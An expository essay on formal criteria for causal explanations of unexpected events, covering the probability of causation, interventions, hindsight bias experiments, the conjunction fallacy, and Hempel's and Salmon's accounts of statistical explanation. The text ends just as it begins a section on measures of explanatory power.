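# Formal criteria for judging causal explanations of unexpected events

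## What a causal explanation of a surprising event claims

A causal explanation of an event is an account of what brought it about. People mostly look for one when the event was unexpected, such as a market crash, a revolution, a cluster of birth defects, or an experimental result that current theory rules out. People explain such events quickly, and hindsight bias (the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it) makes many of their explanations sound better than they are. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have tried to state formal criteria for these explanations: conditions on probabilities and evidence that an explanation has to meet whether or not it makes a good story.

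### What "because" asserts

Ann takes aspirin for a headache and says the headache went away because of the aspirin. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) use this case in *The Probability of Causation* to show how much she is claiming. She states two facts, that she took the aspirin and that she recovered. She also claims that aspirin makes recovery more likely. They illustrate this with an imagined large randomised trial on people like Ann, in which 30% of those who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12% of those who took none. Finally, she makes a claim about herself alone, that without the aspirin she would still have had the headache.

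The trial settles the claim about probability but leaves the claim about Ann partly open. Of 100 people like her, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. If the 12 are all among the 30, aspirin caused 18 of the 30 recoveries, or 60%. But aspirin may also prolong some headaches. In the extreme case, none of the 12 would recover with aspirin, so all 30 recoveries are due to the drug. The probability of necessity, which is the probability that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened, is therefore between 0.6 and 1. A bigger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same person on the same occasion both with and without the pill.

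The lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, here 30/12 = 2.5. This is the source of the legal rule of thumb that a relative risk above 2 proves causation "on the balance of probabilities". Dawid and colleagues point out that a relative risk below 2 does not rule out causation by the same standard, because the true value may be well above one half even when the lower limit is below it.

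The claim that an event "would not have happened otherwise" has further difficulties. It doesn't specify the alternative. Ann might have taken nothing, three aspirins or paracetamol, or she might have gone to bed. The claim can also be false when the cause is a good one. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who comes home tanned after a week in sunny Rome, during which she also went to a tanning salon. She would have been tanned without the salon, yet many people would want to count it as a cause. An event can also have several causes, so it is safer to speak of "a cause" than of "the cause". A man who smoked for twenty years and lived beside a busy road may owe his lung cancer to both the smoking and the traffic fumes, and the probabilities of these two claims can add up to more than 1.

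### Surprise as a number

The surprise of an event is −log P, where P is the probability the event had beforehand. If the logarithm is base 2, surprise is measured in bits. A fair coin comes up heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so the surprise is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and each further head adds one bit. An event that was certain has a surprise of zero. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, which is convenient when an explanation has several steps.

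The sequence HHTHTTHTHH has the same probability as ten heads, 1/1,024, but nobody asks for an explanation of it. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, distinguish the two by picking a feature of the outcome and taking the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. If the feature is the number of heads, ten heads still carry 10 bits of surprise. The mixed sequence has six heads, and a fair coin gives six or more with probability 386/1,024, so its surprise is only about 1.4 bits. The surprise depends on the chosen feature, so whoever asks for an explanation has to say first what was unexpected. That description fixes the target event, which is the surprising event the explanation is meant to explain.

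Information can make an event expected without having anything to do with its cause. For example, learning that somebody takes birth control pills can lower one's surprise that this person did not become pregnant, even when the person is a man and the pills explain nothing. Harding and colleagues repeat this old objection to defining an explanation as anything that removes surprise. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a theory on roughly that idea, and several formal measures of explanatory power start from it too. Under this definition, learning that the coin had two heads would count as an explanation because it reduces the ten bits of surprise to zero.

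### Watching the needle and pushing it

The usual example is the barometer, whose reading goes with rain in "constant conjunction" (Pearl, 2009, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*) but does not cause it. In an invented record of barometer readings and rain, the needle sometimes sticks.

| | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure falls, needle falls | 15 | 12 |
| Air pressure falls, needle sticks | 5 | 4 |
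| Air pressure steady, needle steady | 80 | 8 |
| All days | 100 | 24 |

It rained on 12 of the 15 days when the needle fell, so P(rain given needle falls) is 80%. It rained on 12 of the other 85 days, or about 14%. By this comparison, a falling needle greatly raises the probability of rain.

Now suppose that somebody opens the case every morning and pushes the needle down by hand. It still rains on 24 days in 100. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a factor to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. Pearl writes this as do(x). Here P(rain given do(needle falls)) is 24%, which is the base rate, the frequency of rain when one knows nothing about its causes. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) states the general result that, for any reading y, the probability of the weather given do(y) equals its probability without intervention. Rain has a surprise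 of about 2.1 bits, which drops to 0.3 bits after one sees the needle fall but stays at 2.1 bits after somebody pushes it down.

A causal graph makes the reason visible. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, without loops, so that no chain of arrows leads from a thing back to itself. For the barometer it has three nodes:

needle ← air pressure → rain

The diagram has no arrow between the needle and rain, which are correlated because both depend on the pressure. An intervention that sets the needle by hand removes the arrow from pressure to needle, because the pressure no longer determines the needle's position. The arrow from pressure to rain remains. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the diagram includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes. Adding humidity or cloud, for example, may replace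 the arrow from pressure to rain with a chain of arrows.

Before interventions became the standard tool, philosophers tried to define causes by probability alone: C causes E if E is more probable with C than without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* lists two defects of this simple version. It can't distinguish cause from effect, because whenever C raises the probability of E, E also raises the probability of C. It also counts the falling needle as a cause of the storm. Hans Reichenbach's solution, published in 1956, was to look for an earlier or simultaneous event that "screens off" C from E. In the table, once the pressure has fallen, rain comes on 80% of days whether the needle moved (12 of 15) or stuck (4 of 5), so the needle adds no information about rain beyond what the pressure provides. This method works only if the pressure was recorded, and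 with real surprises the common cause is often unrecorded.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by carrying out the intervention. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, which removes every arrow that would otherwise run into that decision, so Ann can use the 30% and the 12% as they stand. Figures from people who chose for themselves would be harder to interpret, because those who took aspirin may have had worse headaches.

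### Why this, rather than what?

A why-question asks why one thing happened rather than an unspoken alternative, which philosophers call the foil. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) illustrates this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When somebody asked him why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. The questioner meant "rather than not robbing anything", but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

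Which cause explains an event depends on the foil, the alternative with which the event is contrasted. Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses an example in which a peasant blames a famine in India on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton proposes that the cause has to make the difference between the event and the foil. On this view, the drought does not explain why India had a famine rather than a neighbour that also had a drought.

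*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that the foil for a surprising event is usually what people had expected to happen. Besch and Gerstenberg tested a similar claim on 200 people with 15 short scenes, each ending in a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" One group chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for the forecasts made in advance. The three sets of judgments also correlated strongly with each other, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences. Still, the result suggests that people decide what the question was partly after they learn what happened, which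 makes it easy to fit the question and the explanation to each other.

Philosophers dispute whether every explanation has a foil. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, reviews the positions using a piece of copper that burns green. We can ask why it burned green rather than yellow, or why it burned at all, but some philosophers insist that we may also simply want to know what produces a green flame. The dispute matters little for surprising events, because some expectation has failed and we can ask which one.

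### One event and many of its kind

"Jill's heavy smoking during the 1990s caused her lung cancer" is a claim about one woman, while "Smoking causes lung cancer" is about a type of event. The general claim gives only limited support to a claim about a single case, as Ann's range of 0.6 to 1 showed, and tracing the process between cause and effect may not help much. In one example in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019), the probability that a medicine made a patient healthy lies between 0.5 and 1, and observing any number of favourable intermediate steps might raise the lower limit only to 0.58.

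The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that a causal claim about one event doesn't commit anyone to a claim about others. If he bumps the desk with his knee and an inkwell falls over, then saying that the bump caused the spill is, in his view, a complete explanation, and it contains no law. Carl Hempel replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* recounts, that anyone who says "caused" tacitly asserts a regularity linking knocks of that sort to spilled ink, and that without one there would be only a sequence of events. Hempel's reply is useful even to someone who doesn't accept his whole theory. If an explanation generalises, meaning that it also applies to cases other than the one that prompted it, then those cases can also show whether it fails.

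Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, called that possibility of failure falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. No observation would contradict "She was in the wrong place at the wrong time," so that explanation is not falsifiable. Precise claims are easier to test. Bradley Dowden, in LibreTexts' *Criteria for Creating Good Explanations*, compares "eating pickles produces headaches" with the claim that five medium-sized dill pickles bring on a headache within twelve minutes. The second claim would be easy to refute if it were false, and it is worth more if it survives testing.

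A causal claim about a unique event is hard to test this way because nobody can rerun the event without the cause. Pearl (2018) notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that even in ordinary experiments, once patients have been given a drug, one cannot go back and see how the same patients would have fared without it. Lipton observes that we would ideally compare a case with itself, but the best substitute is a similar case. For a revolution or a crash, there may be few similar cases, or none that everybody accepts as similar.

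Gelman (2010), in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, distinguishes forward questions (what will X do?) from reverse ones (why did Y happen?). Reverse questions motivate much of social science, but researchers often answer them through forward questions, which they can study. Haghighat and Janzing add that anyone who blames a rare event on a few unusual causes also implies that everything else in the chain worked as usual, and data from ordinary times can contradict that. Their method for scoring a whole chain depends on this.

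### Chance, and a list of questions

Chance is always a rival explanation. If 1,024 people each toss a fair coin ten times, the probability that at least one of them gets ten heads is about 63%. Someone who then picks out that person and asks how they did it has found a 10-bit surprise by searching for one. A two-headed coin would make ten heads certain, which is 1,024 times as probable as with a fair coin. But if only one coin in a million has two heads, the odds are still nearly a thousand to one that the coin was fair. An explanation can therefore make an event certain and still be almost certainly false. Turning the coin over would settle the matter, because it provides evidence independent of the tosses.

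No single checklist for causal explanations is generally accepted. Dowden's includes fitting the facts, avoiding circularity and being testable; Haghighat and Janzing ask that every event in the chain matter to the target and that the original causes be few. There is no agreed definition of causation to derive a list from either: *Metaphysics of Causation* goes through six main approaches and finds that none gives a complete reductive analysis. The examples above do yield six questions to put to any proposed explanation:

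1. Has anyone said precisely what the target event is, and what they expected in its place?
2. Does the cause raise the probability of the event under intervention, or only under observation?
3. Does each step between the cause and the event hold?
4. Does the claim apply beyond this one event?
5. What observation would refute it?
6. What independent evidence favours it over its rivals, chance included?

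## The Gurkha war experiment: how knowing an outcome makes it seem explained

People rarely ask six questions about an explanation and usually ask only whether it makes sense. Experiments on hindsight bias suggest that this is a poor test, because people who know how an event turned out can make sense of almost any outcome.

### Four endings to one war

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage stops before the war ends and includes facts that favour each side. The Gurkhas fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids, but they had only about 12,000 men.

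In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003), 100 students were randomly split into five groups of 20. One group read the passage unchanged. For each of the other four, Fischhoff added a sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one. The British won the war, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, based on the passage.

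| Outcome | Mean probability, readers with no ending | Mean probability, readers who had read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Readers judged each ending more probable when they believed it had happened. Only one of the four outcomes can occur, yet the right-hand column adds up to 171%, while the middle column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding. A stalemate with a peace settlement carried 3.0 bits of surprise for readers who were given no ending and 1.9 bits for those who believed it had happened, although both groups had the same information about its causes.

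Readers also rated the relevance of twelve facts from 1 to 7. In a group that read the passage in Hebrew, those who believed the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. The difficulty of finding the enemy in the mountains seems to help the Gurkhas, but readers who believed in a British victory rated it 5.7 and those who believed in a Gurkha victory rated it 3.7.

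Fischhoff also used three other passages, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons across the groups, readers who were told an ending gave it a higher probability than readers who were told none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This was true even of false endings, and the largest increase for the Atlanta passage, from 30.8% to 51.8%, was for an ending that had not happened.

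Some of this could be sensible learning. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge could reasonably raise the estimate from 50% to 60%. To test whether readers noticed how the ending had affected their judgment, Fischhoff asked 80 new students to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of readers given no ending. The Gurkha passage itself showed little effect this time. Readers told of a British victory gave it 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from readers given no ending, and two of the other endings received lower estimates from readers who had been told them. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except sampling error.

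In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending again put its probability 8.7 points too high. They also offered more reasons for their estimates than readers in the first experiment who had no ending. Fischhoff suggests this may be because knowing what happened helps people see where to look for reasons. One explanation he considers for the bias is that people who know an outcome build their story backwards from it, and so overlook the ways things might have gone differently. He compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one might have got lost.

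Knowing an outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had occurred, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. People who remember the past this way find few surprises in it, so they see little reason to doubt the theories that failed to predict what happened.

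### How strong the bias is

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) found the bias among 890 people, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) was a preregistered replication, meaning that the researchers publicly committed before collecting data to what they would measure and what result would count against the claim. It tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups, with an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons pooled. A third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, also failed, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Chen and colleagues also successfully repeated a related 1977 experiment on the results of scientific studies, for which FORRT's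 *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records an effect of 0.40 among 608 people.

Two reviews of the wider literature found a modest effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between zero and about a quarter of people, depending on the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. Both reviews found larger effects with general-knowledge ("almanac") questions. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects with real events and case histories, which matters here because the events people want explained are real.

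Even a modest bias weakens "it makes sense" as a test. A test is useful if true explanations pass it more often than false ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this as how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under a rival. If an account of why the Gurkhas won would have satisfied readers nearly as often as an account of why they lost, the likelihood ratio of "this account satisfies me" is close to 1, and the satisfaction is hardly evidence. Fischhoff's readers rated probabilities and facts, not finished explanations, so the size of this ratio is a guess. But they found support in the same twelve facts for four mutually exclusive outcomes.

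### What people reward in an explanation

If people can make the same facts fit any ending, it matters what makes one explanation seem better than another. Psychologists took 24 answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and had 235 people in the United States rate them. The questions concerned history, public health, law and social policy. The researchers also drew a causal graph of each answer and counted the causes with no arrow leading into them. Answers with more of these causes got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64). Ratings correlated more strongly with how well the parts of an answer fitted together (0.82), and less strongly with how well the answer fitted what the reader already knew (0.47). Whether readers found the evidence credible or relevant did not reliably predict their ratings, although with only 24 answers the study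 could have missed a moderate effect.

A second experiment tested the effect of the number of causes alone. For each of six questions, the psychologists wrote two answers with different causes and a third that joined the two. Of 90 readers, 75 gave the joined answers higher ratings on average than the single ones, and no joined answer was rated lower than either of its parts. One question was why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. One answer included a decline in the death rate, which had actually risen slightly. The psychologists suggest that readers want enough causes to make the effect seem inevitable, and assume the stated causes are true while judging an answer.

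Prior belief also strongly influences how people judge explanations. *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power* (Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger, 2017) reports five online experiments with about 200 people each. Participants read reports of invented studies and rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that the hypothesis explained the results. The hypotheses included credible ones, such as a link between steroid use and physical strength, and incredible ones, such as a link between eating pizza and immunity to flu. Credible hypotheses received higher ratings overall in every experiment (1.14 versus 0.26 in the first). Replacing "is associated with" with "causes" raised the ratings of only the incredible hypotheses.

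Participants also preferred results that seemed to generalise. When the sample grew from about five people to about 10,000, the average rating rose from 0.21 to 0.73. Colombo and colleagues used sample size as a proxy for generality, but they acknowledge that a larger sample does not necessarily make a result apply more widely.

Two of the experiments varied how much difference the supposed cause made, which the paper calls statistical relevance. In the strong version of the steroid report, 42% of users were exceptionally strong, compared with 6% of non-users. In the weak version, the figures were 22% and 20%. For credible hypotheses, the strong version scored much higher. For incredible ones, the version made a clear difference only when the report used pie charts instead of percentages. People therefore rate a cause more highly when it goes with a higher probability of the event, but mostly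 when they already believe in the cause.

Thinking of an explanation also makes an event feel less surprising. Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, gave 39 students nine short stories. In one, Rebecca dries herself after a swim and notices that her skin has turned red or, in another version, turquoise. Before rating their surprise from 1 to 7, some students wrote down the first explanation that occurred to them, while the others answered two simple questions about the text. Average surprise was 4.40 among those who gave explanations and 5.27 among the others, and the gap was about the same for ordinary mishaps as for strange ones.

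Foster and Keane conclude that people feel surprised when an event is hard to explain, and they doubt that its probability is the main factor. If so, how surprised people feel is a poor guide to how improbable the event was, as measured by −log P. For example, thinking of a reason for a swimmer's turquoise skin may make it feel less surprising, but it doesn't make turquoise skin any more common among swimmers.

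### The conjunction fallacy

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded the study of such biases, described a woman called Linda in terms that suggest a political activist. Many people think it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For any A and B,

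P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

If 5 in 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, and 4 of those 5 are feminists, the probabilities are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "bank teller and feminist". The extra detail makes the description more coherent, but it cannot increase the number of women who match it.

Explanations gain details in the same way. Suppose someone says the British did badly at first because the mountains hid the enemy. A fuller account adds that the cold exhausted the troops and that the older commanders knew only war in the plains. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being true, there is only a 51% chance that all three are true. The fuller account makes the defeats look more inevitable but is more likely to contain a mistake.

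Preferring the joined answers in the Reddit experiment is not necessarily a fallacy. Events often do have several causes, and an account that names two of them can be worth more than an account that names one. It becomes a fallacy when someone believes the longer account more firmly because it is longer. (The method that Haghighat and Janzing use to score a chain of causes puts a formal price on each added event.)

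### Weighing one value against another

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, try to put these preferences into one framework. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an explanation H after some facts x are known is proportional to its prior probability, meaning its probability before those facts, multiplied by the probability of the facts if H is true. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum can be split further:

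log P(H given x) = Σ log P(xᵢ given H) + log [P(x given H) / Π P(xᵢ given H)] + log P(H) + constant

The separate facts are x₁, x₂ and so on, Σ adds over them and Π multiplies over them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call the first term descriptiveness. It measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. The second term, co-explanation, measures how much better the explanation predicts the facts together than one by one. The third term is the prior, which includes simplicity and everything else that counts for or against an explanation before the facts are considered. The constant is the same for all explanations, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

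An invented case shows the sum at work. A warehouse burns down on a night when the guard was absent and the camera was off. On the ordinary account, each of these lapses happens on one night in eight, independently of the other. On the rival account there was a plot, and the plotters arranged both lapses or neither, with a probability of one half for both. Before anyone knew about the guard and the camera, the odds against a plot were 1,024 to 1. In bits, the comparison looks like this:

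| | Ordinary account | Plot | Advantage of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −6 | −2 | +4 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Prior | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | −6 | −11 | −5 |

The plot predicts the facts 32 times as well (5 bits), but after accounting for the prior, the odds are still 32 to 1 against it, a probability of about 3%. Someone who adds up the same terms but gives the prior only half its proper weight arrives at even odds, despite having all the facts right.

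This is roughly how Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain the appeal of conspiracy theories. Such theories account for odd facts that the official story leaves unexplained, and they connect events that otherwise look like coincidences. Conspiracy theorists give these merits too much weight relative to simplicity or ordinary reasons to trust institutions. The theory looks simple at first, but it becomes more complicated as its defenders try to explain contrary evidence and the cover-up. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain the conjunction fallacy similarly, since calling Linda a feminist connects her political and social activities.

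However, people do not always overvalue connections. When experimenters asked why Lois painted her nails in the shower, participants tended to prefer the answer that she feared spilling polish on an antique rug over the answer that she was obsessive-compulsive, even though the second answer would connect this habit to much else in her behaviour.

The equation holds algebraically for any explanation, so it isn't evidence that people think in these terms. The evidence for that is indirect. People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, which suggests a stable habit of weighing explanations, and one experiment that led people to see false correlations in stock returns also increased their belief in conspiracies. The account also doesn't justify rejecting every conspiracy theory. Some conspiracies are real, and a few more facts like the camera would make the plot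 at the warehouse the better explanation.

Hindsight makes P(x given H) harder to estimate honestly. It should be the probability that one would have assigned to the facts x, assuming H, before knowing them. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that people who already know the facts overestimate this probability. If they overestimate it only for the explanation they have in mind, and not for its rivals, that explanation gets credit for predictions that nobody made.

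### Blame and credit in Congress

Politicians have good reason to supply satisfying explanations, and economists have modelled how a persuader can fit a story to facts the audience already knows. Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2026), in *Blameocracy*, measured how often members of the US Congress make causal claims and how well-founded those claims are. They trained a language model to sort 4.2 million tweets from 2012 to 2023. It classed 16% as blame, which links a political actor to a bad outcome, and 20% as credit, which links one to a good outcome.

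About 414,000 of these blame and credit tweets concerned the economy. Bilotta and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5 mini, compare each claim with standard macroeconomic reasoning. About 10% of the claims held as stated. Another 62% needed minor qualifications, such as a caveat about timing or size, and 28% needed major ones because they hold only under substantial conditions that the tweet leaves out. Under 1% had no ordinary economic argument behind them.

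Blame claims needed major qualification more often than credit claims (44% compared with 16%), but similar shares held as stated (roughly 8% and 9%). The two kinds of claim differed mainly in how much they left out.

These figures do not measure how often politicians are wrong, because the researchers deliberately avoided sorting claims into true and false, the labels depend on one model's interpretation of economics, and a tweet leaves little room for caveats. Still, nearly all the claims had some recognisable mechanism behind them, so a reader who asked only whether they made sense would have accepted nearly all of them. An unstated condition also makes a claim harder to refute, because its author can supply the condition after the prediction fails.

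Blame also brought more political reward than credit. In a survey before the 2020 House elections, support for a representative was about 1 percentage point higher in the week after days on which they tweeted only blame, and the effect faded within two weeks. Days of only credit had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect. Negative tweets that made no causal claim produced no significant rise, so negative tone alone probably does not explain the difference.

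### When plausibility is a good guide

Plausibility is still useful, because people judge it by drawing on what they know about causes. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) studied 23 cases in which people tried to understand complex situations. They describe people building a story as a series of transitions from one state to the next and judging whether each transition is plausible. In one example from the research they review, a bottle rolls off a shelf and smashes on the floor. Most people accept this at once because they have seen fragile things break. If the bottle melts on the floor instead, they reasonably want to know more.

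In Bayesian terms, this kind of background knowledge belongs in the prior. Colombo's participants had good reason to be more skeptical that pizza protects against flu than that steroids increase strength, since one surprising study should not outweigh everything else they knew. People also need a way to quickly discard most explanations of a fire or a famine, because nobody could examine every conceivable one.

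How much we can trust the judgment depends on the knowledge behind it. People have seen many bottles fall, and they learned what usually happens before anyone asked them to explain a particular case. Fischhoff chose events that his readers could reason about but whose endings they did not know. Crashes and revolutions are more like the events in his passages than like a falling bottle, because few people have seen many of them and everyone who explains one knows how it ended. Checking each transition is also not enough, because two stories can be equally plausible at every step and still lead to opposite results.

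Telling people about hindsight bias does not help much. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, and Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warnings have no discernible effect. Helping people to reconstruct how things looked beforehand might work better. Fischhoff's first experiment suggests doing this by giving the facts behind an explanation to people who do not know the outcome and asking them what happened next. If most of them expect something else, those facts did not make the event likely, however well they seem to explain it now.

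## Syphilis and paresis: must a cause make its effect probable?

Syphilis would fail that test as an explanation of paresis. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that damages the brain. It develops only in people who have had untreated syphilis for years, and most of them never get it. If a doctor described an untreated patient to colleagues and asked what happened next, they should answer that the patient did not develop paresis. Yet when a patient does develop paresis, doctors explain it by the syphilis, and few people would object.

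Michael Scriven, who also devised the example of the knee and the inkwell, published this case in 1959. Syphilis is the only cause of paresis, so in Scriven's view it explains a patient's paresis even though nobody could have predicted the paresis. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, puts the share of untreated patients who develop paresis at about 25%. Suppose, using invented figures for easier arithmetic, that 1% of a population has untreated syphilis, 10% of those people develop paresis, and nobody else does. The base rate of paresis is then 1 in 1,000.

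### Hempel's high-probability requirement

Carl Hempel, who disagreed with Scriven about the inkwell example, held that an explanation is an argument whose premises include at least one general law and whose conclusion describes the event. One of his examples comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who took some glasses out of hot suds, put them upside down on a plate, and noticed that soap bubbles grew from under the rims and then shrank back inside. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and contracted as the glass cooled. Anyone who knew these facts and the gas laws could have predicted the bubbles.

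In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel required an explanation of any particular event to show that the event "was to be expected", either with certainty or with reasonable probability. Anyone who had the same information early enough could therefore have used it to predict the event. Hempel did not claim that any information that lets us predict an event also explains it. For example, experiments may give us good reason to expect that a chemical will slow the growth of cancer cells without explaining why it does.

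An explanation that meets this condition is also easier to test on other cases. Galileo had wondered why a pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. Evangelista Torricelli proposed that the weight of the outside air pushes the water up the pipe and can support only a column of that height. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a mercury column only 34/14 feet high, or just under two and a half feet. Torricelli confirmed this by experiment. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above it, and Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme.

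Many laws hold only with some probability, and for these Hempel accepted explanations that make the event highly probable but not certain. If John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin, and most such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, then the penicillin explains the recovery. New information can undo such an explanation. If Jones turns out to have a strain that resists penicillin, a quick recovery was improbable, although every statement in the original explanation is still true. Hempel therefore required the explanation to take account of any more specific group we know the case belongs to, if the probability differs in that group.

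Syphilis makes paresis more probable, but not highly probable, so Hempel had to deny that it explains the patient's illness. He replied to Scriven that a necessary condition for an event does not, in general, explain the event. Only someone who owns a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but we would not explain a man's win by saying that he had bought one.

Hempel dealt similarly with another critic, Barker, who had argued that pneumonia can explain a patient's death even though most patients survive it. In Hempel's view, pneumonia alone does not explain the death. If the pneumonia was very severe and the patient was old or weak, these facts may explain the death, but they would also have let a doctor predict it with the same probability.

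On this view, an explanation of paresis should include whatever distinguishes the infected people who develop it from those who don't. Suppose one person in ten has a hidden trait, independently of infection, and syphilis causes paresis in everyone with the trait and in nobody else. Together, the infection and the trait would make paresis certain, and citing both would explain it better than citing syphilis alone. But discovering the trait would not show that doctors had been wrong to blame syphilis, so it is hard to see why they should have waited for that discovery before doing so.

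### Salmon's alternative: statistical relevance

High probability is not enough for an explanation either. The man on birth control pills was certain not to become pregnant, but the pills were not the reason.

In *Statistical Explanation*, Wesley Salmon (1971) replaced Hempel's requirement of high probability with statistical relevance. A factor is statistically relevant to an event within a group if the event is more or less probable among members with the factor than in the group as a whole. The pills are irrelevant because a man has no chance of becoming pregnant with or without them. Syphilis is relevant because it raises the probability of paresis from 0.1% to 10%.

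According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an explanation of this kind gives the event's probability in the whole group, divides the group into subgroups with different probabilities, and identifies the subgroup the case belongs to. No other relevant factor may divide any of the subgroups further. For paresis, the explanation is that the probability is 0.1% overall, 10% with syphilis and zero without it, and that this patient had syphilis. The effect does not have to be probable. Salmon later wrote that high probability "per se has no particular virtue". *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* recounts his view that physics can explain why a particular carbon-14 atom decayed within a short interval, even though its decay in that interval was very improbable.

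Salmon accepted this view's odd consequence that the same facts can explain opposite outcomes. If two men have untreated syphilis and only one develops paresis, the infection and the 10% chance of paresis explain both why one man developed it and why the other didn't. Salmon's defenders compare this to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time by pure chance. Once we know about the toss and the bias, we understand tails as well as heads, because nothing else influenced the result.

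Some philosophers conclude instead that statistics explain only why paresis is more common among people with syphilis, and not why a particular patient has it. But we know that this particular patient could not have developed paresis without syphilis. The infection also explains why he has paresis rather than an uninfected neighbour, but not why he has it rather than another infected man, so Hempel's complaint is justified for that second comparison.

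Another weakness of statistical relevance as a criterion is that a factor can count as explaining an event it made less likely. In one example, half of all streptococcus patients recover quickly, but only 10% of untreated patients with a resistant strain do. On Salmon's account, the resistant strain and the lack of treatment still explain why one of these untreated patients recovered quickly. The requirement that no further factor divide the subgroups is also very strict. Quantum physics may satisfy it, but medicine probably never does, since age, general health and much else affect recovery.

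Statistical relevance also does not determine the direction of causation. Air pressure affects both the barometer reading and the weather, but the same pattern of relevance would arise if the barometer reading affected the pressure and the pressure affected the weather. To tell these cases apart, one has to know what happens when someone intervenes to change one of the variables.

### Four measures of explanatory power

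Several philosophers and computer scientists have treated explanation as a matter of degree. Their measures all start from P(y), the probability of the target event y before anyone knew about the proposed cause x, and calculate how x changes it.

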